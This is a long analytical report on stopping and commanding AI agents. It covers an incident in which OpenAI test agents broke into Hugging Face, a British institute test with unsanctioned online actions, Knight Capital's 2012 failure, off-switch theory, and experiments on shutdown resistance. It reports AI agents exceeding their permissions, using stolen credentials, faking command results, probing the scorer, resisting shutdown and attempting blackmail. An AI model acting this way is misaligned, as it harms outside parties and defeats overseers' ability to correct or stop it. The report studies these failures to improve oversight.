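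Any agent could post under any name, and on 13 July one accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically so others could check who sent them. At least 19 agents adopted the method, although one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### What the agents treated as permission

The agents' instructions did not permit an attack on Hugging Face, and many agents acknowledged this in their reasoning. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using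 stolen credentials.

Some agents asked other agents on the message board for permission instead of asking a person. One that had found a way to send email asked whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent complied. A third noted that nobody on the board had put a hold on some credentials it had obtained, and apparently took this as permission to explore what they gave access to. Under OpenAI's ranking of instructions, text that an agent merely finds has no authority, so posts on the board could not authorize anything.

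Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that had tried to alert a human. They found three to six that considered it and none that did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, and others wrote that they had no way to reach anyone. A reporting channel might help the second group, but it would not help the first.

### Why they attacked Hugging Face

The logs are much better evidence of what the agents did than of why. The first explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that they were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's August report still describes them as searching for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored.

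One reason for this conclusion is that the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, so submitting the flags would have been enough.

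When Wijk and colleagues analysed the 100 agents that joined at the peak hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or records. That order is plausible, since an agent that already has the answer gains little by stealing it. The percentages are uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol did the classifying and the investigators had no time to check it closely. The model had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained command results that agents had faked, although the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

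The transcripts show little sign that the agents meant to cause harm. A Hugging Face employee who helped to reconstruct the attack told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' intent matters for how to train the next model, but it made no difference to whether Hugging Face's private code was safe.

### When people could have stopped them

OpenAI had formal authority over the tests throughout and could have ended them at any time. The table shows when somebody had enough information to act.

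| Date | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw the notes and the forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report mentions no stop |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and the message board | They advised that no stop was needed |
| 5 July | Responders found an intruder in the package service | They replaced the service, and tests resumed two days later |
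| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion but not its source | It shut the agents out |
| 19 July | An alert again led OpenAI to ExploitGym | OpenAI began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | The two companies matched stolen credentials | OpenAI blocked the test completely |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The best opportunity to respond was on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, because responders already knew which test was involved and that the agents were communicating. They could have seen that the isolation had failed without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face.

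Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. After it shut the agents out, they broke further into OpenAI's systems. Perez warns that stopping an AI system at one point may leave it running elsewhere, as happened here.

Even the final stop was slow. Responders began ending the runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, more than five and a half hours after the 12:03 alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

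### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every version of the research model, but it later found another, which it shut down on 29 July. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack and of models derived from it. OpenAI will decide case by case which models to run again, under tighter network limits and closer monitoring. Its report gives no date for resuming training of the research model.

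OpenAI's monitoring software now reads models' reasoning as well as their actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software finding a problem. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had covered the alert on 19 July, they would have been expected to pause the activity by 13:03, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

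OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert. On 27 June, the test continued unless somebody stopped it. Oktenli similarly proposes that a military system should abort a serious action when no human responds. Such a rule suits tests because a false alarm only wastes some computing time and delays the work.

### The British test

A second incident gives some idea of how often agents exceed their limits under such conditions. From 25 to 28 July, agents being tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations without permission. In 10 of 122 runs of AISI's cybersecurity challenges, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to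 GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed and AISI knows of no resulting harm, according to its technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026).

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could be between about 5% and 14%, even if every run was independent. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Out-Law reports that AISI also hadn't told the agents explicitly what they were forbidden to do online. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had an instruction that ruled out other methods.

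AISI also reacted faster than OpenAI. On 28 July it noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and Cyber Daily reports it began investigating within an hour. It then ended the tests. The unsanctioned activity had lasted up to three days, whereas OpenAI's agents had been back on the internet for more than 11 days before the alert that led to their being stopped.

### A badly run test or a wider loss of command

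There is a strong case that the attack on Hugging Face resulted from a badly run test. OpenAI had turned off safeguards and given the agents impossible tasks, large computing budgets and a service they could communicate through. OpenAI's training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program instead found a way to copy the original, and received full credit.

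OpenAI reports that models can become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym when they run with the software and standing instructions that its customers use. It also believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI was assessing its own products, and it calls some of the experiments preliminary, but closer monitoring and clearer limits would probably have helped.

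Those mistakes do not explain everything the agents did. The first notes appeared in May, when an agent whose task involved no hacking needed a missing protein database. In Britain, models from two companies exceeded their limits. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have improvised message boards. Of the 533 agents that had been on the OpenAI agents' message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly.

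This high rate of joining makes the hundredfold improvement less reassuring. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 6% of them. A rate 100 times lower would still leave 12 agents, and one was enough to start the board. Better safeguards might also make the other agents less willing to join, but OpenAI's figure does not measure this.

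OpenAI lost command of this group, because the agents set new aims that it had neither chosen nor noticed. It could still stop them, and the runs ended once staff decided to end them. The attack is therefore weak evidence that people cannot command large groups of agents, but stronger evidence that testing agents one at a time is not enough, because an agent that would not have started an attack may still join one.

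## Knight Capital's failed attempt to stop its trading system in 2012

On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, knew within minutes that something was badly wrong, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop. Knight's trading software was flooding the market with orders that no customer had placed. One of the staff's attempts to fix the software made the flood worse. The orders continued for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

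The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described the failure in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### An old function on the eighth server

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, SMARS, routed orders to the market. Other parts of Knight's software passed SMARS a "parent" order, such as a customer's request to buy 1,000 shares. SMARS then sent out "child" orders, perhaps ten for 100 shares each, to wherever the shares were available.

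SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter of the shares traded showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if anything activated it.

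Seven years later, Knight's programmers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would handle small investors' orders. The programme was due to start on 1 August. The programmers reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once activated Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would activate the new code instead.

SMARS ran on eight servers. Staff began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, but a technician did not copy it to one server. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The same flag now activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. The Patriot commander's order to bring launchers to ready had a similar weakness, because its effect depended on a mode he did not know about.

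### The 45 minutes

Knight's staff received the first warnings between 8:01 a.m. and the opening of trading at 9:30, when some customers' orders for early trading triggered 97 emails from an internal system. The emails referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled", which named the function responsible for the problem. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, so staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem later either.

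The SEC gave no clock times between the opening of the market and the end of the flood of orders. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, a New York Times report from the same week by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, fills some of the gap. It compares trading volume across the whole exchange with the average over the previous seven days.

| Time in New York | What happened |
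|---|---|
| 8:01 | The emails begin |
| 9:30 | Trading opens, the eighth server starts sending endless child orders, and senior staff see large positions building up |
| First minute | Volume on the exchange is 12% above average |
| Third minute | Volume is 116% above average |
| "Within minutes" | The exchange contacts Knight |
| 9:58 | Volume peaks at about six times the average, then falls sharply |
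| 10:15 | Volume is close to average again |

The sharp fall in trading volume after 9:58 suggests that Knight stopped most of the unintended orders at about that time and took longer to stop the rest. However, exchange-wide volume is only an indirect measure of one firm's trading.

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. That is nearly 19,000 trades per order and about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74, it had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own and would have to buy later. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10%, so its own orders were probably pushing prices against it.

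Staff could see that positions were growing but not why. The unwanted shares went into an account that also held positions from other sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the shares came from. Knight's main risk display showed positions only after trades had taken place and fell behind when trading was heavy. It did not sound an alarm or show each account's limit, so the person watching had to know the limits already. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the customers' orders as complete, but SMARS did not receive that information. In Chin and colleagues' terms, sensing partly worked, but interpretation failed.

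### The repair that spread the fault

Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while SMARS was still trading. At some point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders continued to arrive with the flag set to "yes", and the flag now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

If Knight distributed the flagged orders evenly, the share reaching Power Peg rose from one-eighth to all. Before the removal, disconnecting one server would have stopped the unwanted orders, but afterwards staff had to deal with all eight. The fault was also harder to trace, because one faulty server is easier to find when the other seven are working properly.

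Restoring the old code was still a reasonable thing to try. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), John Allspaw, an engineer who has run large web systems, argues that nobody should be surprised when engineers respond to trouble after a software release by restoring the last version that worked. But Knight's old version had worked only because no order carried the flag. Staff restored the code while incoming orders still carried it, a combination Knight had never tested.

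Allspaw objects to treating the SEC's order as an accident investigation, because the SEC's job was to establish which rules Knight had broken. He would want to know why the technician believed all eight servers had the new code, and why the staff thought removing it would help. The SEC answered neither question, so it is hard to judge how careless anyone was. But the explanation of how the removal spread the fault does not depend on what the staff were thinking.

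### Stopping everything or repairing one part

Repairing one part of a system keeps the rest working, so it is the better choice if the diagnosis is right and the repair is quick. Stopping everything requires no diagnosis but interrupts work that was going well. At Knight, a rough comparison of the costs strongly favours stopping.

The flood of orders cost an average of about $10 million a minute. Knight Capital (2012) reported revenue of $397.4 million for the third quarter of 2011, or about $6 million per trading day. Closing the whole firm for a day would have cost less in revenue than one average minute of the flood. Even a repair that was certain to work would have been cheaper than closing only if it took less than about 36 seconds. If lost customers had made the closure ten times as expensive, staff would still have had only about six minutes to finish the repair.

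They could also have disconnected SMARS alone, without knowing which server was at fault. SMARS generally handled about 1% of US share trading, compared with 10% for Knight as a whole.

Nobody at Knight had these figures at 9:35. Knight was also a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that others can trade. Cendrowski (2012) explains in *Why Knight won't be the only one* that market makers must stay open unless there is a major error, whereas other high-speed traders can stop trading as soon as they sense trouble. A flood of orders this large was surely a major error, but someone had to decide that it was while relying on a delayed display.

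Other traders were nevertheless astonished that Knight took so long to stop the system. One told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a minute or two would have surprised him, and another said that every firm he had worked for had an automatic kill switch. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC did not report who was allowed to order a disconnection. The firm had the authority to stop trading and its technicians could change the code on the servers, but an employee who was able to disconnect SMARS may not have felt entitled to do so.

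Allspaw doubts that written procedures would have helped much, because engineers learn to diagnose failures through practice and often have to improvise. This is a good argument about repairing a system but a less convincing one about stopping it, because a person can disconnect a system without knowing what is wrong with it. Knight could have told its staff to disconnect SMARS whenever it sent out far more orders than customers had placed, and to investigate afterwards. Staff would still have needed to rehearse this to know which command to use and who could give it.

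They would also have needed to know that their managers would support them. Allspaw (2019) contrasts Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which found a fault in its systems in July 2015 and halted trading. He and three colleagues praised the exchange for accepting a sure loss to avoid a possibly larger one, but The New York Times published an article calling the halt unnecessary. Stopping a system early causes a loss that everyone can see, and the person who stopped it often cannot prove that anything worse would have happened.

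Stopping SMARS did not reverse the trades it had already made. Knight arranged to sell its unwanted shares to Goldman Sachs at a discount. The exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, The Trade reports. Knight's own shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Knight survived by raising $400 million from investors, and in 2013 it merged with Getco, one of those investors.

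### An automatic limit on total exposure

A limit on total exposure caps how much a firm can have at risk at any time. If software checks each order against the limit before sending it, it can block orders that would exceed the limit even if nobody has noticed or understood the fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted shares, but nothing blocked further orders when the account exceeded it.

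The table shows the effects different limits might have had, assuming that Knight's positions grew steadily to their final total of $6.65 billion and that smaller positions would have lost the same proportion of their value, about 7%.

| Limit on total positions | Time until trading stops | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $0.1 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
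| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The orders came slowly at first, so the real times would have been longer. The losses might have been smaller than those in the table, because smaller positions move prices less. Even a loose limit of $1 billion would probably have prevented most of the damage.

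A firm-wide limit would have had to be well above $2 million, because a market maker routinely holds far more than that. A limit that is too low will shut down a healthy system on a busy day, perhaps when other traders most need a market maker. The limit also has to count orders that have been sent but not yet filled. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but they ignored such orders, and SMARS was sending millions of them.

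One of Knight's trading groups already had software that automatically shut down certain strategies when their profits or losses went outside set limits. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and added a step to a checklist, but it did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

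### What the rules required before and after

US rules already required such a limit. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply in stages from July 2011. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) required a broker to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject any order that would take the firm past a preset capital threshold or that appeared to be a duplicate. The chief executive had to certify each year that the firm complied.

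Knight's compliance staff reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Most of Knight's checks for mistaken orders ran before orders reached SMARS, so they could not catch mistakes that SMARS made.

Allspaw criticises the phrase "reasonably designed" because regulators tend to apply it after an accident, when any design that failed looks unreasonable. A commenter on his article with experience of such systems replied that the SEC had prescribed the necessary controls years in advance and Knight had not installed them. The commenter has the better argument about the capital threshold, because although firms can disagree about where to set it, Knight had no firm-wide threshold that could block an order.

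Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what it lost in the failure. The SEC (2013) said the case was the first enforcement action under the rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, limited its exposure and responded to incidents.

The rule seems to have changed little. DFIN (2026), a vendor's guide for brokers, still describes the duty to block orders above a preset threshold. SEC staff guidance from April 2014 left the size of that threshold to each broker's "reasonable business judgment", according to Mondaq. The SEC also drew up a separate regulation on technology failures, Regulation SCI, but Kitchen Soap says it was aimed mainly at exchanges.

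### Why Knight was an easy case

Power Peg was fixed code that did not learn or have goals. It would have stopped trading as soon as staff cut its connection to the market, and it could not have looked for another way to trade. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, broke further into OpenAI's own systems after Hugging Face shut them out. Knight's staff needed about 45 minutes to stop Power Peg, even though this was a much simpler task than stopping a system that resists.

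A limit that would have worked at Knight might not stop an AI agent. SMARS could not have raised its own limit or opened a second account to get around it. An agent with administrator access might be able to do both, so the limit would have to run on a system that the agent cannot change.

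## Whether an AI system lets itself be switched off

Knight Capital's program did nothing to prevent staff from stopping it, but a more capable system might be able to disable its own off switch. It could also have a reason to, because it cannot finish a task once it is switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A system with a goal and the means to interfere could therefore resist being switched off even if it had no fear of death.

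### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would do better to leave its switch alone. Their game has one person and one robot, which is considering an action worth U to the person. The robot aims to do what is best for her but does not know U exactly. It moves first and has three choices:

- act at once, which gives her U
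- switch itself off, which gives her 0
- tell her what it proposes and wait, so that she can allow the action or switch the robot off

Suppose the person knows U and never makes a mistake. She allows the action and gets U if U is positive, and switches the robot off and gets 0 if U is negative. Either way she gets the larger of the two, written max(U, 0). The robot does not know U, so it values waiting at E[max(U, 0)], where E[ ] means the average over everything it considers possible. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is at least as large as both E[U], the value of acting, and 0, the value of switching off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot considers both positive and negative values of U possible.

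For example, say U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to the person is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she lets the good action through and blocks the bad one.

The result holds only if her decision carries information about U. If a random event such as lightning triggered the switch, the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

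### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Acting is still worth 2, so the robot should defer only if e is at most 0.4. The table shows the same calculation for a more confident robot.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Highest error rate at which it should defer |
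|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In each row, the limit equals the robot's own estimate of the chance that it is wrong. A confident robot therefore has little reason to obey anyone, even if its confidence is unjustified. A robot that wrongly believes it is 99% likely to be right will bypass a person who errs only 2% of the time.

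Sometimes a machine should ignore the person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Deferring makes more sense when the possible harm is larger. A robot that is 99.9% sure an action will gain 10 units, but would otherwise lose 1,000, should still defer to a person who errs up to 9% of the time. If the possible loss were only 10, the limit on the person's error rate would be 0.1%.

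In the paper's own model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how sharply the person's chance of allowing an action rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions closely follow the action's value. The second is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

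### Objections to relying on uncertainty

Making a machine as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem, because a machine with no idea what people want cannot choose a useful action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the resulting loss grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from. They also acknowledge that the person in their game is the machine's only source of information. A machine with other sources might disable its off switch, investigate for itself and then decide.

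The uncertainty also may not last. As a machine learns what a person wants, it moves down the table and has less reason to defer. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior gains less from checking a subordinate who is usually right. Here the machine also gains less from being checked, so a good record reduces both sides' incentive to maintain supervision.

Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to stop should itself change the machine's estimate, because it is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose a robot is 95% sure that an action is good, and a person who errs 1% of the time tells it to stop. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is harmful rises from 5% to 84%, so the robot should stop. If the person errs 20% of the time, the probability rises only to 17%, and the robot should carry on. The reply works for people the machine has good reason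 to trust, and fewer commanders might meet that condition as machines improve.

### Interruptions during training

A machine can also learn from experience to avoid its off switch. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns which bring rewards. If interruptions reduce its rewards, it may learn to avoid the places where they happen. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, call an agent safely interruptible if it does not learn to prevent interruptions or to seek them. They prove that a common method called Q-learning already has this property and that another, Sarsa, needs only a small change to have it.

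The difference comes from how each method scores a step. For example, a warehouse robot might earn a reward of 10 for delivering through a doorway, or 8 for taking a longer route. Staff at the doorway turn it back on half its trips, and it then earns nothing. Sarsa learns from what the robot did next, so it averages 10 and 0 and values the doorway at 5, and the robot switches to the longer route. Q-learning scores a step by the best action available afterwards, even if staff forced a different one. It still values the doorway at 10, so the robot keeps going where staff can stop it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, summarises the general remedy as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

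This removes one cause of resistance. But even if nobody has ever interrupted an agent that can plan, it may work out that shutdown would end its task.

### The shutdown problem

The off-switch game assumes a machine that aims to serve the person. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, doubts that engineers will be able to build one reliably, and asks only for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that these requirements conflict. The theorems treat an agent's preferences as patterns in its choices, so they do not assume that it has feelings.

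The first theorem applies to agents that choose consistently and think at least one step ahead. Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button isn't pressed, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what happens when it is.

It would be safer if the agent did not care whether its shutdown button was pressed, but the second theorem makes this unlikely. For example, an agent might discover between 0 and 5 facts, in either a short run that ends in early shutdown or a long run. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 4, it must prefer a long run with 5 to that short run. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. Of the 36 possible pairs of short and long runs, the agent can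 be indifferent about at most 6, so in at least 30 it has a reason to want the button pressed or unpressed.

According to the third theorem, a patient agent will accept a loss now to get the outcome it prefers later. If it would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step, it will also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering those 101. Impatient agents would give up less, but they would also be less useful.

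Engineers could train an agent to avoid interfering with the shutdown button. Thornley objects that the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference it encountered in training, or that a large enough reward might outweigh what it had learned. Nobody can yet inspect a model well enough to rule out either possibility.

One possible way around the second theorem is to drop its assumption that the agent can rank any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. In work that Thorstad describes, Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents in simple grid games to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The agents collected coins efficiently but chose the length of the game more or less at random. Thorstad objects that this wastes a lot of value. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 9, such an agent collects 5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects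 9. That loss might be acceptable for a drone that must never resist recall, but less so for a rescue robot that could save more people by working longer.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects the two lines of theory by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a person.

Thorstad also disputes what Thornley's theorems imply. A dog may prefer eating something foul to dropping it, yet drop it when told to, because the order changes what it prefers. Likewise, an agent that gives weight to human wishes would treat shutdown after an urgent request differently from shutdown in general. This is a fair point about the theorems, but it assumes that training has given the agent some regard for those wishes. Thorstad is also discussing agents on the verge of causing an existential catastrophe.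 Commanders need machines to stop in much more ordinary situations, where a request carries less weight and an unfinished task may seem more important.

### Conflicting instructions or self-preservation

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

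The wording of the instruction greatly affected how often models resisted shutdown. When the user's message included an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and 2% when it stated that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

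The researchers had told the models to finish the problems, so the high rates that some readers took as a sign of self-preservation could instead have come from models following the instruction they treated as more important. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this in 2025. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions also explained how to let the shutdown happen. It also disappeared when the models were told that the shutdown would delete them and that a more capable system would replace them. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more in that case, so the result is good evidence against self-preservation in those models.

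Confusion is a less convincing explanation for Grok 4, which resisted shutdown in two-thirds of runs even after being told that shutdown took priority over its task. Thorstad replies that this was one model out of thirteen, on one task where nobody could be hurt. Another experiment is harder to attribute to unclear instructions, because nobody had given the model an ambiguous order to stop. Anthropic's Claude 4 inferred from fictional company emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and it tried to blackmail him into cancelling. However, the scenario was artificial, and a single result cannot show how often a model would do the same in real use.

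Why a model fails to stop matters less to a commander than to someone studying AI motives. If the model stops only when the order is worded a certain way, the commander may not find that wording in time, as perhaps happened to Summer Yue with her email agent.

### Stop requests in the middle of real work

The models in those experiments are now more than a year old. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested seven newer ones. They inserted a request to stop partway through recordings of agents working on software tasks, then observed what each model did next. The requests took six forms, including a plain "Stop now, please", a notice that the task was cancelled and a warning that the budget had nearly run out. Models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the trusted operator.

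Across 63,000 trials, models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests in one set of programming tasks, 3.6% in another and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' work. In the recordings, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the test without signatures and separately hid false stop requests in files that the agents read. The table shows the results for the programming tasks with the highest failure rate.

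| Model | Did not comply, signature available | Did not comply, no signature | Obeyed a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

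When shutdown requests were unsigned, the models that obeyed their operator most reliably also tended to be the easiest for an intruder to stop. An agent that distrusts every request is harder to sabotage this way, but it may also ignore its commander. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of unsigned requests but none of those it could verify, which suggests that much of its apparent resistance to shutdown was caution about who was asking.

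Suspicion does not explain all the failures. In the developers' recordings, the reason the models gave most often, at 26%, was that the task came first. When the budget warning told Kimi K3 to cease all activity, it wrote that it had to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. Stated reasons may not be the real causes, and in one set of tasks the models gave no explanation for about half the failures. In 77% of the failures in the runs without signatures, the model kept working without refusing or asking for more time, so software that watched only for refusals would have missed these cases.

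These rates are far below the 88% to 95% of the earlier experiment, but the tests are too different for the gap to measure progress. Biyani and colleagues tested only whether a model complied once a request arrived, not whether it would try to prevent one. They blocked the commands that models proposed and did not check whether a model that agreed to stop would stay stopped. Two other AI models, acting as judges, rated the programming transcripts as very likely to be tests, so the tested models may also have recognised them as tests and behaved better than usual. The developers' recordings looked more natural. The study also begins with somebody asking the agent to stop, whereas Perez found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents of AI harm.

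### When many agents share a task

The off-switch game has only one robot, so it does not model how a commander's error rate depends on the number of machines submitting proposals. Suppose the officer in the earlier drone example decides correctly on every proposal she examines and guesses on the rest, getting half of those wrong. The table uses the attention figures from that example and assumes that each drone calculates a 60% probability that its action is good.

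| Drones | Proposals she examines | Her error rate | Value of deferring to her | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 5% | 5.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 20% | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.8% | 49% | 1.1 | 2 |

With nine drones, each drone does equally well by acting or by asking her. With a hundred, a drone designed to serve her should bypass her, even though it is no more confident than before. If, instead of guessing, she approves everything she has not examined, deferring is never worth less than 2, so the drones have no reason to bypass her. But with a hundred drones, she then blocks a harmful action in fewer than 1% of cases, so deferring to her makes almost no difference.

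The game also sets the value of switching off at 0. But when robots work together, stopping one can do harm, as when one of two robots carrying a stretcher halts on a staircase. To tell whether a stop is safe, the person needs to know what the other robots are doing.

Safe interruptibility in a single agent does not automatically extend to several agents learning together. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues point out that agents can learn from each other's interruptions as well as their own. If staff often stop one warehouse robot at a doorway, the others may learn to avoid that doorway. The paper shows that agents that learn independently can remain safely interruptible if they can detect interruptions and exclude those experiences from their learning.

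An agent may also have a reason to protect another agent, even without any loyalty to it. If one drone needs a second drone's images to finish its search, losing the second drone would set back that search, much as the first drone's own shutdown would. Yujin Potter and colleagues studied such protective behaviour in language models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), which Biyani and colleagues cite.

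A shutdown must also stop every agent in the group. *Human Control* (2023) counts a system as shut down only if any subagents it has created have shut down too, and it distinguishes an agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. The attack on Hugging Face shows why both points matter. When the main coordinators stopped on 12 July, the remaining agents continued, and in one team an agent took over the job of a teammate that had stopped responding.

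The risk that at least one agent ignores a stop request also grows with the number of agents. If each of 100 agents independently had a 3.6% chance of ignoring the request, the chance that all of them would stop would be under 3%. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 0.3%, it would be 74%. Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently, so nearly all of them might stop on one occasion and many carry on the next. Cutting the agents' power or network access would not depend on how each model responds to a stop request, provided that none of the agents can reach those controls.

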